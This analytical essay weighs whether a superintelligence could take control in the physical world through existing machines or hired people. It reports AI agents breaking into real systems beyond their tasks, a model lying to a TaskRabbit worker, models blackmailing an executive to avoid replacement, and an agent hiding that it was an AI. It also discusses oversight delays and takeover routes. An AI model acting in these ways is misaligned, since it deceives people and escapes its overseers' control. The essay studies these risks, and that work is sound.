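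The developers had asked these models to break into a fictional target and told them that they had no Internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests. The models mostly took what they found to be part of the exercise. When there were signs that the targets were real, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this and continued, Mythos 5 suspected it but reasoned its way back to believing in the simulation, and an internal research model stopped. Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

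The company also warns against reading much into the difference between the models, because these were three separate accidents, not a designed comparison. The figure of six in 141,006 also doesn't measure how often an agent would succeed if it meant to get out. But the runs do show some ordinary limits. One model tried several ways to raise the money for a phone number and failed at all of them, and a system would have to be much better at raising money to change the world through it.

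In a similar incident, Google's Gemini model reached the systems of three real companies during a security test in May 2026, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life. The article calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic dates its own earliest incident to April.

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, although nobody had asked it to attack anything. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. In the Medicare portal, it retrieved non-public data, read parts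 of the internal files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, deleted anything or kept its access.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the hack as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", which fits what the agent reached. He also said the agent's contact with three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal. Documents that came out later contradict him about one of them, the Institute of Health and Welfare.

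The political effects were larger than the digital ones. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. This shows that a small digital act can have large effects once people respond to it. It isn't evidence that agents can steer governments, because the agent was looking up spending figures and wasn't trying to influence policy.

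Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between what a person permits a system to do and what the system can cause. They point out that written restrictions work only if technical controls and procedures enforce them. The Medicare agent had permission to look up statistics, but it could also get into the server. According to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, voluntary guidance from American security agencies dated 16 October 2026 defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or adversary directing it. The article also mentions British tests in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live Internet without causing harm.

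All of these agents changed or copied information on machines that belonged to someone else, so premise 1 is no obstacle to a program with a network connection. But the effects were small, and none of the agents is known to have kept its access after people noticed. The known cases are also a biased sample, because Anthropic and OpenAI found them by searching their own records of what their models had done, and nobody would have such records for a copy running on hardware outside the developers' control.

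### How much time people would have

Sotos points out that a superintelligence's plan may have to wait for objects that do not yet exist, such as a radio transmitter every 1,000 feet across the whole world. He calls this delay, during which people could still stop the plan, a vulnerability window.

Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence might be so far ahead of people that it could foresee and evade every defence. Sotos replies that a superintelligence need not see everything, and need not become invulnerable at the moment it becomes superintelligent. He adds that snakes, with their tiny brains, bite five million people a year and kill about a hundred thousand. Snakes have no plan, so they are a weak model for organised resistance, but they show that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't protect a body from harm.

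Such a window helps only if people know there is something to stop, and in 2026 they often did not. The Medicare intrusion happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, and the company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. According to Information Age, the email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the agency took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the company found it in late July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to contact by then had noticed anything.

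Sienicki and Sienicki describe one way of intervening in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then act, so a delay in detection holds up every later step. Once other people or programs have acted on a harmful output, stopping its source prevents further damage but does not undo earlier damage. They also note that some safeguards can act before anybody understands what is wrong. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an automatic security check removed the model's code from public circulation after about an hour, weeks or months before anyone at the company knew of it.

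These delays concern files, which can change without anyone seeing. Transmitters, factories and cranes are much harder to overlook because somebody has to order them, deliver them and find space for them. A plan that needs a lot of new equipment therefore gives people more time and more chances to notice. This supports premise 2 where the goal is lasting control, at least if the equipment looks suspicious. If it looks like an ordinary commercial project, as most construction sites do, people may see all of it and have no reason to object.

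### From data to machinery

The machine half of premise 2 concerns whether existing equipment could do enough physical work for a program. The best evidence that software can control such equipment against its owners' wishes comes from attacks by humans. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Outside analysts estimated that it disabled about 1,000 of them. Most attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

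Teams of people planned both operations, so neither is evidence of what an AI can do. They are still relevant to premise 2, which is about the lack of effectors. At Natanz and the Ukrainian substations, the attackers used machines that other people had built, installed and connected to power, rather than sending robots. If a human team can do this through software, the channel exists, and whether a particular AI could use it depends on its abilities and access.

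The damage in both cases was also temporary. Iran replaced centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. Ukrainian staff drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. To keep the electricity off, the attackers would have had to stop the staff, which a program could not do by sending another command to the same equipment.

Sotos lists "systems denial" among possible threats to civilisation, meaning that society might be unable to function without its Internet-connected systems. He considers the risk debatable because civilisation managed well enough in 1995 without depending on a global Internet. But people can return to older methods only where they have kept the equipment and the skills. Ukraine's substations still had manual controls. A company that had scrapped its manual controls and retired the people who could use them would take much longer to recover.

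*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI. *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* (Yeni Şafak) reports that hackers in France interfered with supermarket refrigeration, spoiling food and starting fires.

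So far, AI is known only to have assisted in real attacks of this kind. Dragos, an industrial security company, described an attacker who used commercial AI models, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. The models identified a system at a water utility that might have given access to its physical controls. Help Net Security reports that there was no evidence the attacker reached those controls.

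Laboratory tests have gone further. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton built an isolated imitation of a factory in Virginia, with hundreds of devices, including real industrial controllers and a robotic arm. Leading AI models achieved all eight goals it set them. In one test, a model got from the edge of the network to the factory's control zone in just over 16 minutes, and in the last, a model took control of the arm and moved it. Help Net Security reports that the models mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but in far less time than the days it used to take several specialists.

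This is the closest the evidence comes to an AI moving an existing machine against its owner's defences, but people had to approve every action that could have a physical effect. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, another opinion article, adds that Booz Allen did not name the models, that it chose both the goals and the setting, and that nobody has independently replicated the results. One controller also initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. The models often found another way, but a setting that someone has to change on the machine itself is an obstacle to a system without a body.

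The security company Frenos tested 10 models on plans for attacking water and power systems, and it judged the plans from the three best commercial models viable about 90% of the time. Some plans left out critical steps or assumed access that the model did not have, so the result is weaker than the 90% figure suggests and depends a good deal on what Frenos counted as viable. Frenos also stressed that it had not shown that AI could choose targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

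No public evidence shows an AI agent causing physical damage outside a laboratory on its own initiative, but it would be unwise to rely on that for long. The agents of 2026 got into real organisations' systems by accident, and models in a laboratory did much of what an industrial attack requires. A superintelligence would by definition be far more capable than either. I think the more important limit is that existing machines can do only what somebody built and equipped them to do, which greater intelligence doesn't obviously change.

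That limit matters much more for building than for breaking. Stuxnet could make centrifuges destroy themselves, but no program could have used them to build anything. A steel mill with computer controls might roll the bridge's girders on a program's instructions, and the program might not need to break in. Anthropic has announced a preview, for a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers, of a shared specification that lets AI agents operate physical devices. Karnofsky expects companies to hand over control of many more machines, including robots, because doing so will be profitable.

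Even with the owner's full permission, though, the program could get girders from the mill only if someone had delivered the raw steel, and nothing in the mill could set a finished girder on a pier. One wrong command might stop the mill, but building the bridge would take thousands of correct commands to machines owned by many different firms. People currently do most of the work between the steps those machines perform.

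## Getting people to do the physical work

To get a finished girder set on its pier, a program would need a crane crew, and crane crews already work for clients they never meet. If a program could become such a client, people would do much of the work that existing machines can't. Premise 2 would then fail for any project that enough people were willing to work on.

A program could get people to do physical work by paying them, persuading them to help, deceiving or threatening them, or holding lawful authority over them, as a site manager does.

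| Way | What the program needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | Money, an identity that can hold and spend it, and a means of checking the work | Workers do the job badly, or cost more than the result is worth |
| Persuading | An audience that trusts it and cares about what it offers | People refuse, or lose interest before the work is finished |
| Deceiving or threatening | A believable story or a hold over someone, and secrecy | The victim sees through it or reports it |
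| Lawful authority | A company or government that will delegate it | The owners take it back, or staff misunderstand or ignore orders |

### Paying

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an early test with paid helpers. For about a month in 2025, the company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It could also email Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company and Anthropic's partner in the test, to ask for someone to restock or inspect the shop at an hourly rate. People from Andon Labs did the work. They had agreed to this beforehand, so the test does not show how strangers would have reacted.

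The model was much worse at earning the money to pay workers. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that sell online for $15. It also made up a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. A human client who behaved this way would soon have trouble finding people to work for them.

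In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a second report on the same project, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money. By December 2025 the business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and had to step in when the models got into awkward situations with customers. *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked a similar machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A program that pays people to work for it has to protect its money from this kind of persuasion.

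A program without human helpers can look for them online. RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise tasks directly to people. It claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and more than 776,000 by the time JURIST published its legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). Its front page, *Hire humans for any task*, later claimed more than 787,000 profiles. These are the company's own counts of people who offered to work, and they don't show how many were hired.

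*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 public listings on RentAHuman on 20 February, with 50,953 applications between them. Of the listings, 99 had been posted through channels meant for software, although a person may have been directing the software. Only 37 were marked "completed", and 35 of those recorded no worker as hired. A reporter who looked for work on the site that month earned nothing (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, Ars Technica, 2026).

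By 31 May there were more listings, but few clearly came from AI. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 tasks, all but one of them from RentAHuman. The client was labelled human in 676 and an agent or bot in 72, and those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. Nobody outside the platform can check the labels, which were unreliable in February, when all 99 listings from software channels were labelled "human". More than half of the 779 tasks were marked "cancelled", and two rival sites were almost empty. In October, Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, quoted RentAHuman's founder as saying that most listings still came from people who run or use agents.

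A program with money can reach many willing workers, but there is little evidence that agents hire them on their own initiative. The low demand may be due more to today's agents, or their owners, than to the workers.

A program that pays people for work also needs a way to check it. About half of the tasks YeckehZaare examined involved physical action, and 37% required a photograph as proof. But a photograph of a painted girder doesn't show whether anyone cleaned the steel underneath. Construction clients hire inspectors to check this. A program could do the same, but it would have to pay the inspectors and work out whether to trust them.

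### Persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are better evidence than changes of opinion because donors give up money. But a donation is a single act, whereas setting girders takes months of cooperation.

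People sometimes act on a program's output even when the program has no plan to influence them. If Anyone Builds It cites a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. It also cites the users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that flattered them. The parade shows that text can gather a crowd with little effort, but people who come to watch a parade won't necessarily do anything else. The protest is closer to what a superintelligence would need, because people took a model's side against the company that controlled it, and OpenAI restored the model for a time.

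Persuasion can also fail. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 122 runs in which agents worked on the live Internet. During these tests, a model pressured the maintainer of a piece of software, who refused. We can't infer from one refusal how often people would refuse, but it illustrates how persuading a particular person differs from finding someone who will agree. A fundraiser who is refused can try the next house, but a program that needs a permit for a bridge may have only one planning office to convince.

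### Deceiving and threatening

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes the best-known case of an AI deceiving a hired worker. Before the model's release, testers from the Alignment Research Center had it ask a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a visual puzzle of the kind that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had impaired sight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The testers had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the site on the model's behalf, so the model did less by itself than many retellings imply.

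The worker asked the right question and accepted a false answer, probably because nothing about the job gave them a reason to ask another. The lie may not have been necessary, because hundreds of thousands of people have since signed up to a site that openly offers them AI clients.

A program can also mislead people by leaving things out. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers see a description of their own task but not its purpose. For this reason, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that hiring sites need filters that can recognise dangerous combinations of harmless-looking steps. Dividing a project this way works best when the pieces stay separate, because a crew that assembles the whole structure can see what it is building, even if the welder who made a bracket did not know what it was for.

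To threaten someone, the program must know something damaging about them or control something they need. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, set in fictional companies, models from several developers sometimes tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The tests cannot show whether a real executive would give in. In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky suggests that AIs might threaten political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs, since cooperation from a few such people could be very useful. But those people have lawyers, security staff and direct access to the police. A crane driver would be easier to threaten, but could do only one person's work and would have a strong reason to tell someone about the threat.

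### Holding authority over workers

Andon Labs went further than the office shop by putting a program in charge of employees. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card.

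Luna, an AI that runs a shop in San Francisco, found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Luna also interviewed and hired the staff, but did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one applicant remarked that Luna's camera seemed to be off, Luna answered that it had no face. The employees open the shop, fill the shelves and watch for thieves, for $22 to $24 an hour, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026).

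A program has directed the physical work of strangers for months, but it relied on a company's legal authority. Andon Labs signed the lease, obtained the permits and legally employs the staff. Fortune (2026) reports that these workers have guaranteed pay and full legal protection. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the wages. Without a company behind it, a program may only be able to make offers. During the second round of Project Vend, the model tried to recruit an Anthropic employee as a security guard at $10 an hour. It backed down when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire and that the wage was below California's legal minimum.

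Luna has also managed people badly. Mistakes in its rota closed the shop for several days. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but forgotten it, and acted only after people at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules. They reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Another employee confirmed the dismissal in Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*. One of the founders said a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. The shop had still not made a profit.

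Workers sometimes know better than the manager. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on a café where another of the company's agents ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When the agent suggested using a high-speed oven instead, the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. A robot that simply followed instructions might have cooked them. People are less obedient because they can question an order, but this can also make them more useful, particularly to a system that has never seen the site.

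A more capable program might not need most of Andon Labs' supervision. According to JURIST, the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned some 40 years ago that a company could lose all its humans without outsiders noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same. Contractors who received drawings and payments from such a company would have little reason to ask who had made the decisions. The people whom Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit could also conceal a program by holding its property in their own names. But that would give them power over the program, because they could sell the property or remove its servers.

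### Workers with cameras and earpieces

In all of these experiments, the workers already knew how to do their jobs. The strongest version of the argument that people could do a superintelligence's physical work doesn't require this. Each worker would wear a camera and an earpiece, and the superintelligence would watch and give step-by-step instructions. The worker's eyes, hands and balance would do roughly what a robot's sensors and local controllers do, while the superintelligence did the planning. Someone who had never worked in construction could then help build a bridge.

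In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview by 80000_Hours (2025), Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, says he expects superintelligent systems to begin with the human economy and pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. The systems could hire people who know nothing about construction, tell them through their phones which part goes where, and correct their mistakes. He calls such a worker a "moist robot". He expects this stage to be temporary, because the people would be building factories for the robots that would replace them.

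This plan would cost $46 billion a year in wages alone if it employed a million people for 2,000 hours a year at $23 an hour, the middle of Andon Market's range, though wages are far lower in many countries. It also needs a government to create the zones, and it depends on lawful authority because a workforce that large could not be secret. Kokotajlo assumes that rivalry between countries would create enormous pressure to allow the plan.

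In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Ajeya Cotra asks whether a population of AIs could keep going with millions of robots and only a thousand or so people doing unskilled work under instruction. Lee accepts the principle. He thinks one AI model could make all the high-level decisions for a society of willing people with cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

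He thinks such a society would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions. Much physical work happens in places far apart, such as a particular mine in Chile or the top of a particular telephone pole, and somebody has to be there even if machines do 99% of the job. He also doubts those people would put up with it, or at least hopes they wouldn't. Cotra thinks this is why the number matters. If the AIs needed only hundreds or thousands of people, a few who were coerced or had willingly changed sides might be enough.

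A superintelligence directing beginners through an earpiece can tell them only what it knows. Lee notes that workers in chip factories know things about particular machines that no textbook contains, so a superintelligence might have to learn these things from the workers it wanted to replace. It would also have to notice a worker's mistakes through a camera, which shows where a hand is but not how tight a bolt is.

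*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) provides some evidence on how much expert advice helps beginners. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with the help of AI models or with the Internet alone. AI advice did not significantly increase the share who completed the core series of tasks, which was the main outcome. About 5% of the AI group completed it, compared with about 7% of the Internet-only group.

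This result counts against the idea that good advice immediately turns a beginner into a skilled worker. It matters for claims like the one in If Anyone Builds It that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with laboratory access. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The models dated from mid-2025, and participants had to ask them for help, whereas Kokotajlo imagines a far more capable system that watches every movement. Laboratory work may also be unusually unforgiving, since a labourer who misplaces a part can often just remove it.

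### People who can refuse

Those who think that a superintelligence needs robots can argue that human workers are too unreliable for any task they would object to. A robot under a program's control would set a girder when told to, but a person can ask what the girder is for, refuse, go on strike or call the police.

The usual reply is that most people would not know whom they were working for, or would not mind. Some evidence from the hiring sites supports both claims. Mehta and Deshkumar found that workers cannot reliably tell whether their client is a person or a program. Pérez Colomé describes a listing that offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles outside Porto City Hall for 10 minutes and record a video. Somebody did it, although the listing gave no reason for the task. But the task was harmless, and the same person might refuse to cut a power cable, even for €9,000.

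A refusal matters more if the person then reports the job to the police. If nine people out of ten turn a job down and say nothing, the program can ask ten times as many people, and RentAHuman had far more applicants than jobs. But a single report can expose the whole project. If each of *n* workers independently has a probability *p* of reporting something, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in 1,000, a project with 10 workers has a 99% chance of staying secret, one with 1,000 workers has about a 37% chance, and one with 10,000 workers has a chance of less than one in 20,000.

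Real workers don't act independently, because they talk to one another and one newspaper article could make all of them suspicious on the same day. But *p* could be very close to zero for tasks that look ordinary, and a report does no damage if the authorities ignore it. Still, the calculation suggests that Cotra's few hundred people would be so much more dangerous than Lee's tens of millions because a small group can keep a secret that a large workforce can't.

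Many projects don't require secrecy. Even if everyone working on a bridge knew that the client was a program, they would have nothing to report as long as the permits were in order. A superintelligence could get people to build factories and power stations in the same way.

The objection is stronger if the goal is lasting control, because the system could no longer rely on people's ignorance once they wanted to stop it. It would need enough workers who did not mind, were afraid, or depended on it too heavily to quit. Karnofsky expects some to accept a promise of better treatment under the new order, and the users who wanted GPT-4o back suggest that a program could have loyal supporters. But those users were asking a company to restore a product they liked, which is much less than working against other people on its behalf. The workers in the shops and on the hiring sites could also quit whenever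 they liked and lose only their wages.

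## How far thinking can replace physical experiment

Premise 3 holds that a superintelligence with a loyal construction crew would still have to wait while the crew drilled into the river bed, because it could not skip this step by thinking harder. If the premise is wrong, computation could replace most physical trials, and a few people or machines might be enough to act on the result. If it is right, a lot depends on how many trials a project needs and how many can run at once.

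### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly imagines that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on the web on 12 February 2045. He expects "not much" to happen the next day. He thinks people who expect an instant transformation confuse intelligence with work, and he calls the belief that thought alone can solve problems "thinkism". Nobody can find out how cells age by reading everything already published, because the published experiments don't contain the answer. Finding it requires new experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. A computer can run a model of a cell very fast, but people still have to test the model against real cells, which live at their usual speed.

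Better thinking can sometimes get new knowledge out of existing data, so Kelly goes too far in also claiming that physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory of gravity, but nobody could explain the discrepancy until Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. A better thinker could have got more out of the same data decades earlier. Even so, physicists wanted a fresh test of the theory, and astronomers could not carry out a famous one until the solar eclipse of 1919.

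The argument is mainly about time. Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, and denies only that discoveries would come within a minute, a day or a year. His conclusion that readers can relax doesn't follow, because a transformation would still matter if it took 10 years. He also says that useful AIs must be "embodied in the world", but his examples require only that somebody does the experiments, and a hired laboratory could do them. Waiting for experiments does help anyone trying to stop a hostile plan, because it lengthens what Sotos calls the vulnerability window.

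### How much a few observations can teach

Eliezer Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite view in *That Alien Message*, a story from 2008. In a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards, stars begin to change brightness, one every second. Over about a month and a half they transmit 4,194,304 bits, which seem to form a picture. After years of analysis, two theories remain. In one, the picture is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. A second picture arrives 10 years after the first and fits the five-dimensional theory better. The third requires a major revision, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect.

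Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky accepts a limit on what anyone can learn from data. The answer to a yes-or-no test, which is one bit, can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. Singling out one of *N* equally likely possibilities therefore takes at least log₂ *N* such tests on average. But he argues that human scientists learn far less from their data than this limit allows.

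A better thinker can need fewer experiments by choosing them well or by inventing a better instrument, although somebody then has to build the instrument. Suppose a 1,024-metre power cable on the bridge site has broken, and the break is equally likely to be in any metre. A crew that checks one metre after another may need 1,023 tests. If the crew instead checks whether power reaches the midpoint, and keeps halving the section that contains the break, it needs only 10, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. No amount of intelligence could reduce the average below 10 with yes-or-no tests. But an instrument that sends a pulse down the cable and times the echo can find the break in one measurement, because the time of an echo carries more information than a yes or no.

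The apple is a less convincing example. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for its fall differ by less than one part in a billion, which is too small for a webcam to record, so three frames would fit both theories. A system that considered every simple theory would have the right one on its list without knowing which it was. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be under consideration, so this objection does not refute him, but it limits what follows from his claim because an engineer has to know which theory to build on. The same problem arises in his story, where a civilisation of geniuses can't decide between two theories until the next picture arrives.

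In the comments on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which Yudkowsky contributed, a reader suggested a proof of concept in which someone would give the three frames to a program that already implements these principles of inference and see whether it produced general relativity. Another reader replied that if general relativity is wrong, a clever enough program would not produce it and would fail the test because it was right. That is a fair objection to the test, but the claim about the apple still has no evidence beyond the story, in which Yudkowsky decided how much the pictures would reveal.

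The story also gives its thinkers half a billion years for what takes the senders three days, which makes them about 60 billion times faster. The AI that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) works at 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times, three days would allow 300 days of thought. Millions of copies could think at once, but that is not the same as one line of thought lasting half a billion years. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that any system is also limited in how fast it can draw conclusions. Yudkowsky illustrates the theoretical limit by imagining infinite computing power, which no real system would have.

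### From a few orders to a new technology

At the end of *That Alien Message*, the people of Earth turn out to be living in the senders' simulation. The humans get access to the senders' network and send orders to a few laboratories, and the products lead in stages to a new molecular-scale manufacturing technology. The senders never suspect anything. Kelly quotes and rejects a similar scenario, in which a new superintelligence finishes the design in a few hours and receives what it ordered two days later.

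If this worked, a system that started with no robots could go from sending messages to having its own machines. Existing laboratories would be enough to begin with, so premise 2 would fail, and the system could quickly get its own bodies if it still wanted them. This makes the scenario one of the most important in the dispute. It requires that the laboratories accept the orders, that the system can calculate how matter will behave accurately enough, that the design works almost the first time, and that such a technology is possible.

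Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing, and Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued publicly in 2003 about whether it could work. Smalley argued that no machine could place atoms one by one, as the idea seemed to require, because its fingers would be too big and would stick to the atoms they were handling. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that living cells already build things with molecular machines. Smalley answered that those machines work in water and can make only a limited range of materials.

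Cells prove that some kind of molecular manufacturing is possible, but not that the more powerful kind in the scenario is. A superintelligence might find a design that neither man thought of, or it might only discover sooner that Smalley was right.

Current laboratory work also casts doubt on the assumption that the design works almost the first time. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) presents ProtoPilot, a system that turns a user's goal into instructions for laboratory robots. According to the paper, automated experiments rarely succeed in one attempt because samples get lost, steps fail and yields vary, so ProtoPilot revises its instructions based on the results. A superintelligence would make fewer design mistakes, but it could still lose a sample in a laboratory it had never seen.

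### Counting the experiments

Suppose that a project takes 300 days of thinking and 100 experiments of three days each, and that each experiment depends on the result of the one before. With *H* days of thinking, a thinking speed *s*, and *n* experiments of *d* days, the total time is:

*T* = *H*/*s* + *nd*

Suppose a project needs 300 days of thinking and 100 experiments, run one after another, that take three days each. At normal speed it takes 600 days. Making the thinking 1,000 times faster reduces it to 0.3 days, but the experiments still take 300, so the project finishes only about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would only halve the total time. If better thinking also cuts the number of experiments to 10, the total falls to 30.3 days.

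| Speed of thinking | Experiments in sequence | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 600 days | none |
| 1,000 times faster | 100 | 300.3 days | 2.0 times |
| Normal | 10 | 330 days | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 10 | 30.3 days | 19.8 times |

Kelly and Yudkowsky could both accept this arithmetic. Kelly is right that faster thinking alone achieves little when experiments take up half the total time, while Yudkowsky claims that a superior mind would need far fewer experiments (a smaller *n*). They disagree about how many experiments better thinking saves, and the answer probably varies greatly by field.

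The formula counts only experiments that must run one after another. If the project could run its 100 experiments in 10 batches of 10, it would also finish in 30.3 days, but it would need 10 times as much equipment for each batch. More laboratories can therefore make up for limited insight, and vice versa. Premise 3 bears on the number of bodies because a system that needs many trials quickly also needs many hands or machines to run them.

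### Amodei's limits

Amodei suggests treating intelligence as economists treat labour. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a project that is waiting for an experiment gains little from more intelligence. He lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent system:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, materials, hardware and people all take their own time, and many experiments have to follow one another.
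- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so small errors in a forecast grow exponentially.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and institutions slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would respect many of them.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

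Complexity limits even a system with excellent instruments. Suppose errors in a wind forecast double every day, and a superintelligence measures today's weather 1,000 times more accurately than anyone else. Its forecasts would stay useful for only about 10 days longer, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly 1,000. Human constraints are a different sort of limit, because a system could ignore some of them if it did not care about laws or about the people its experiments harmed.

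Amodei predicts that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to 10 years, a speed-up of about 10 times. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year. He argues that experiments and hardware need an "irreducible" number of attempts because some facts can't be deduced. In the worked example, finishing 10 times faster means cutting 100 sequential experiments to about 20. A speed-up of 100 times would leave room for only about two, so almost everything would have to go right the first time.

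He bases his optimism on the history of biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. He also thinks scientists could have made many of them much earlier. His example is the gene-editing method CRISPR, which came about 25 years after biologists first noticed the natural system behind it. Researchers spent part of those years doing the experiments that revealed what the natural system was for, which weakens the example. He also thinks most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large population of AIs could work on many of them at once.

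A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, asks how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or get round these bottlenecks, given far more intellectual work than civilisation has ever put into any topic. Amodei partly agrees. He expects intelligence to find ways round most limits in the long run, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with faster in vitro ones, and treats only physical laws as absolute. They disagree about how long this would take, which is hard to estimate when the shortcuts are unknown.

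In January 2026, Amodei repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the physical world's response time might limit such a system. By June he was a little more optimistic about doing without experiments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that AI simulation or analysis may soon replace many slow and expensive steps in drug testing, including some animal tests. This could save a lot of time, because drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the American and European regulatory process. But this is a forecast about methods that regulators have yet to accept, and people would first have to compare the simulations with real patients.

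Amodei's overall forecast has hardly changed. In 2024 he wrote of transforming medicine in seven to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, but he still expects that it could cure most major diseases in the next five to 10 years, which is the same period. Five to 10 years may simply be a round number, but an unchanged forecast is what one would expect from someone who thinks that experiments, not thinking, will limit progress.

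### Where computation is enough

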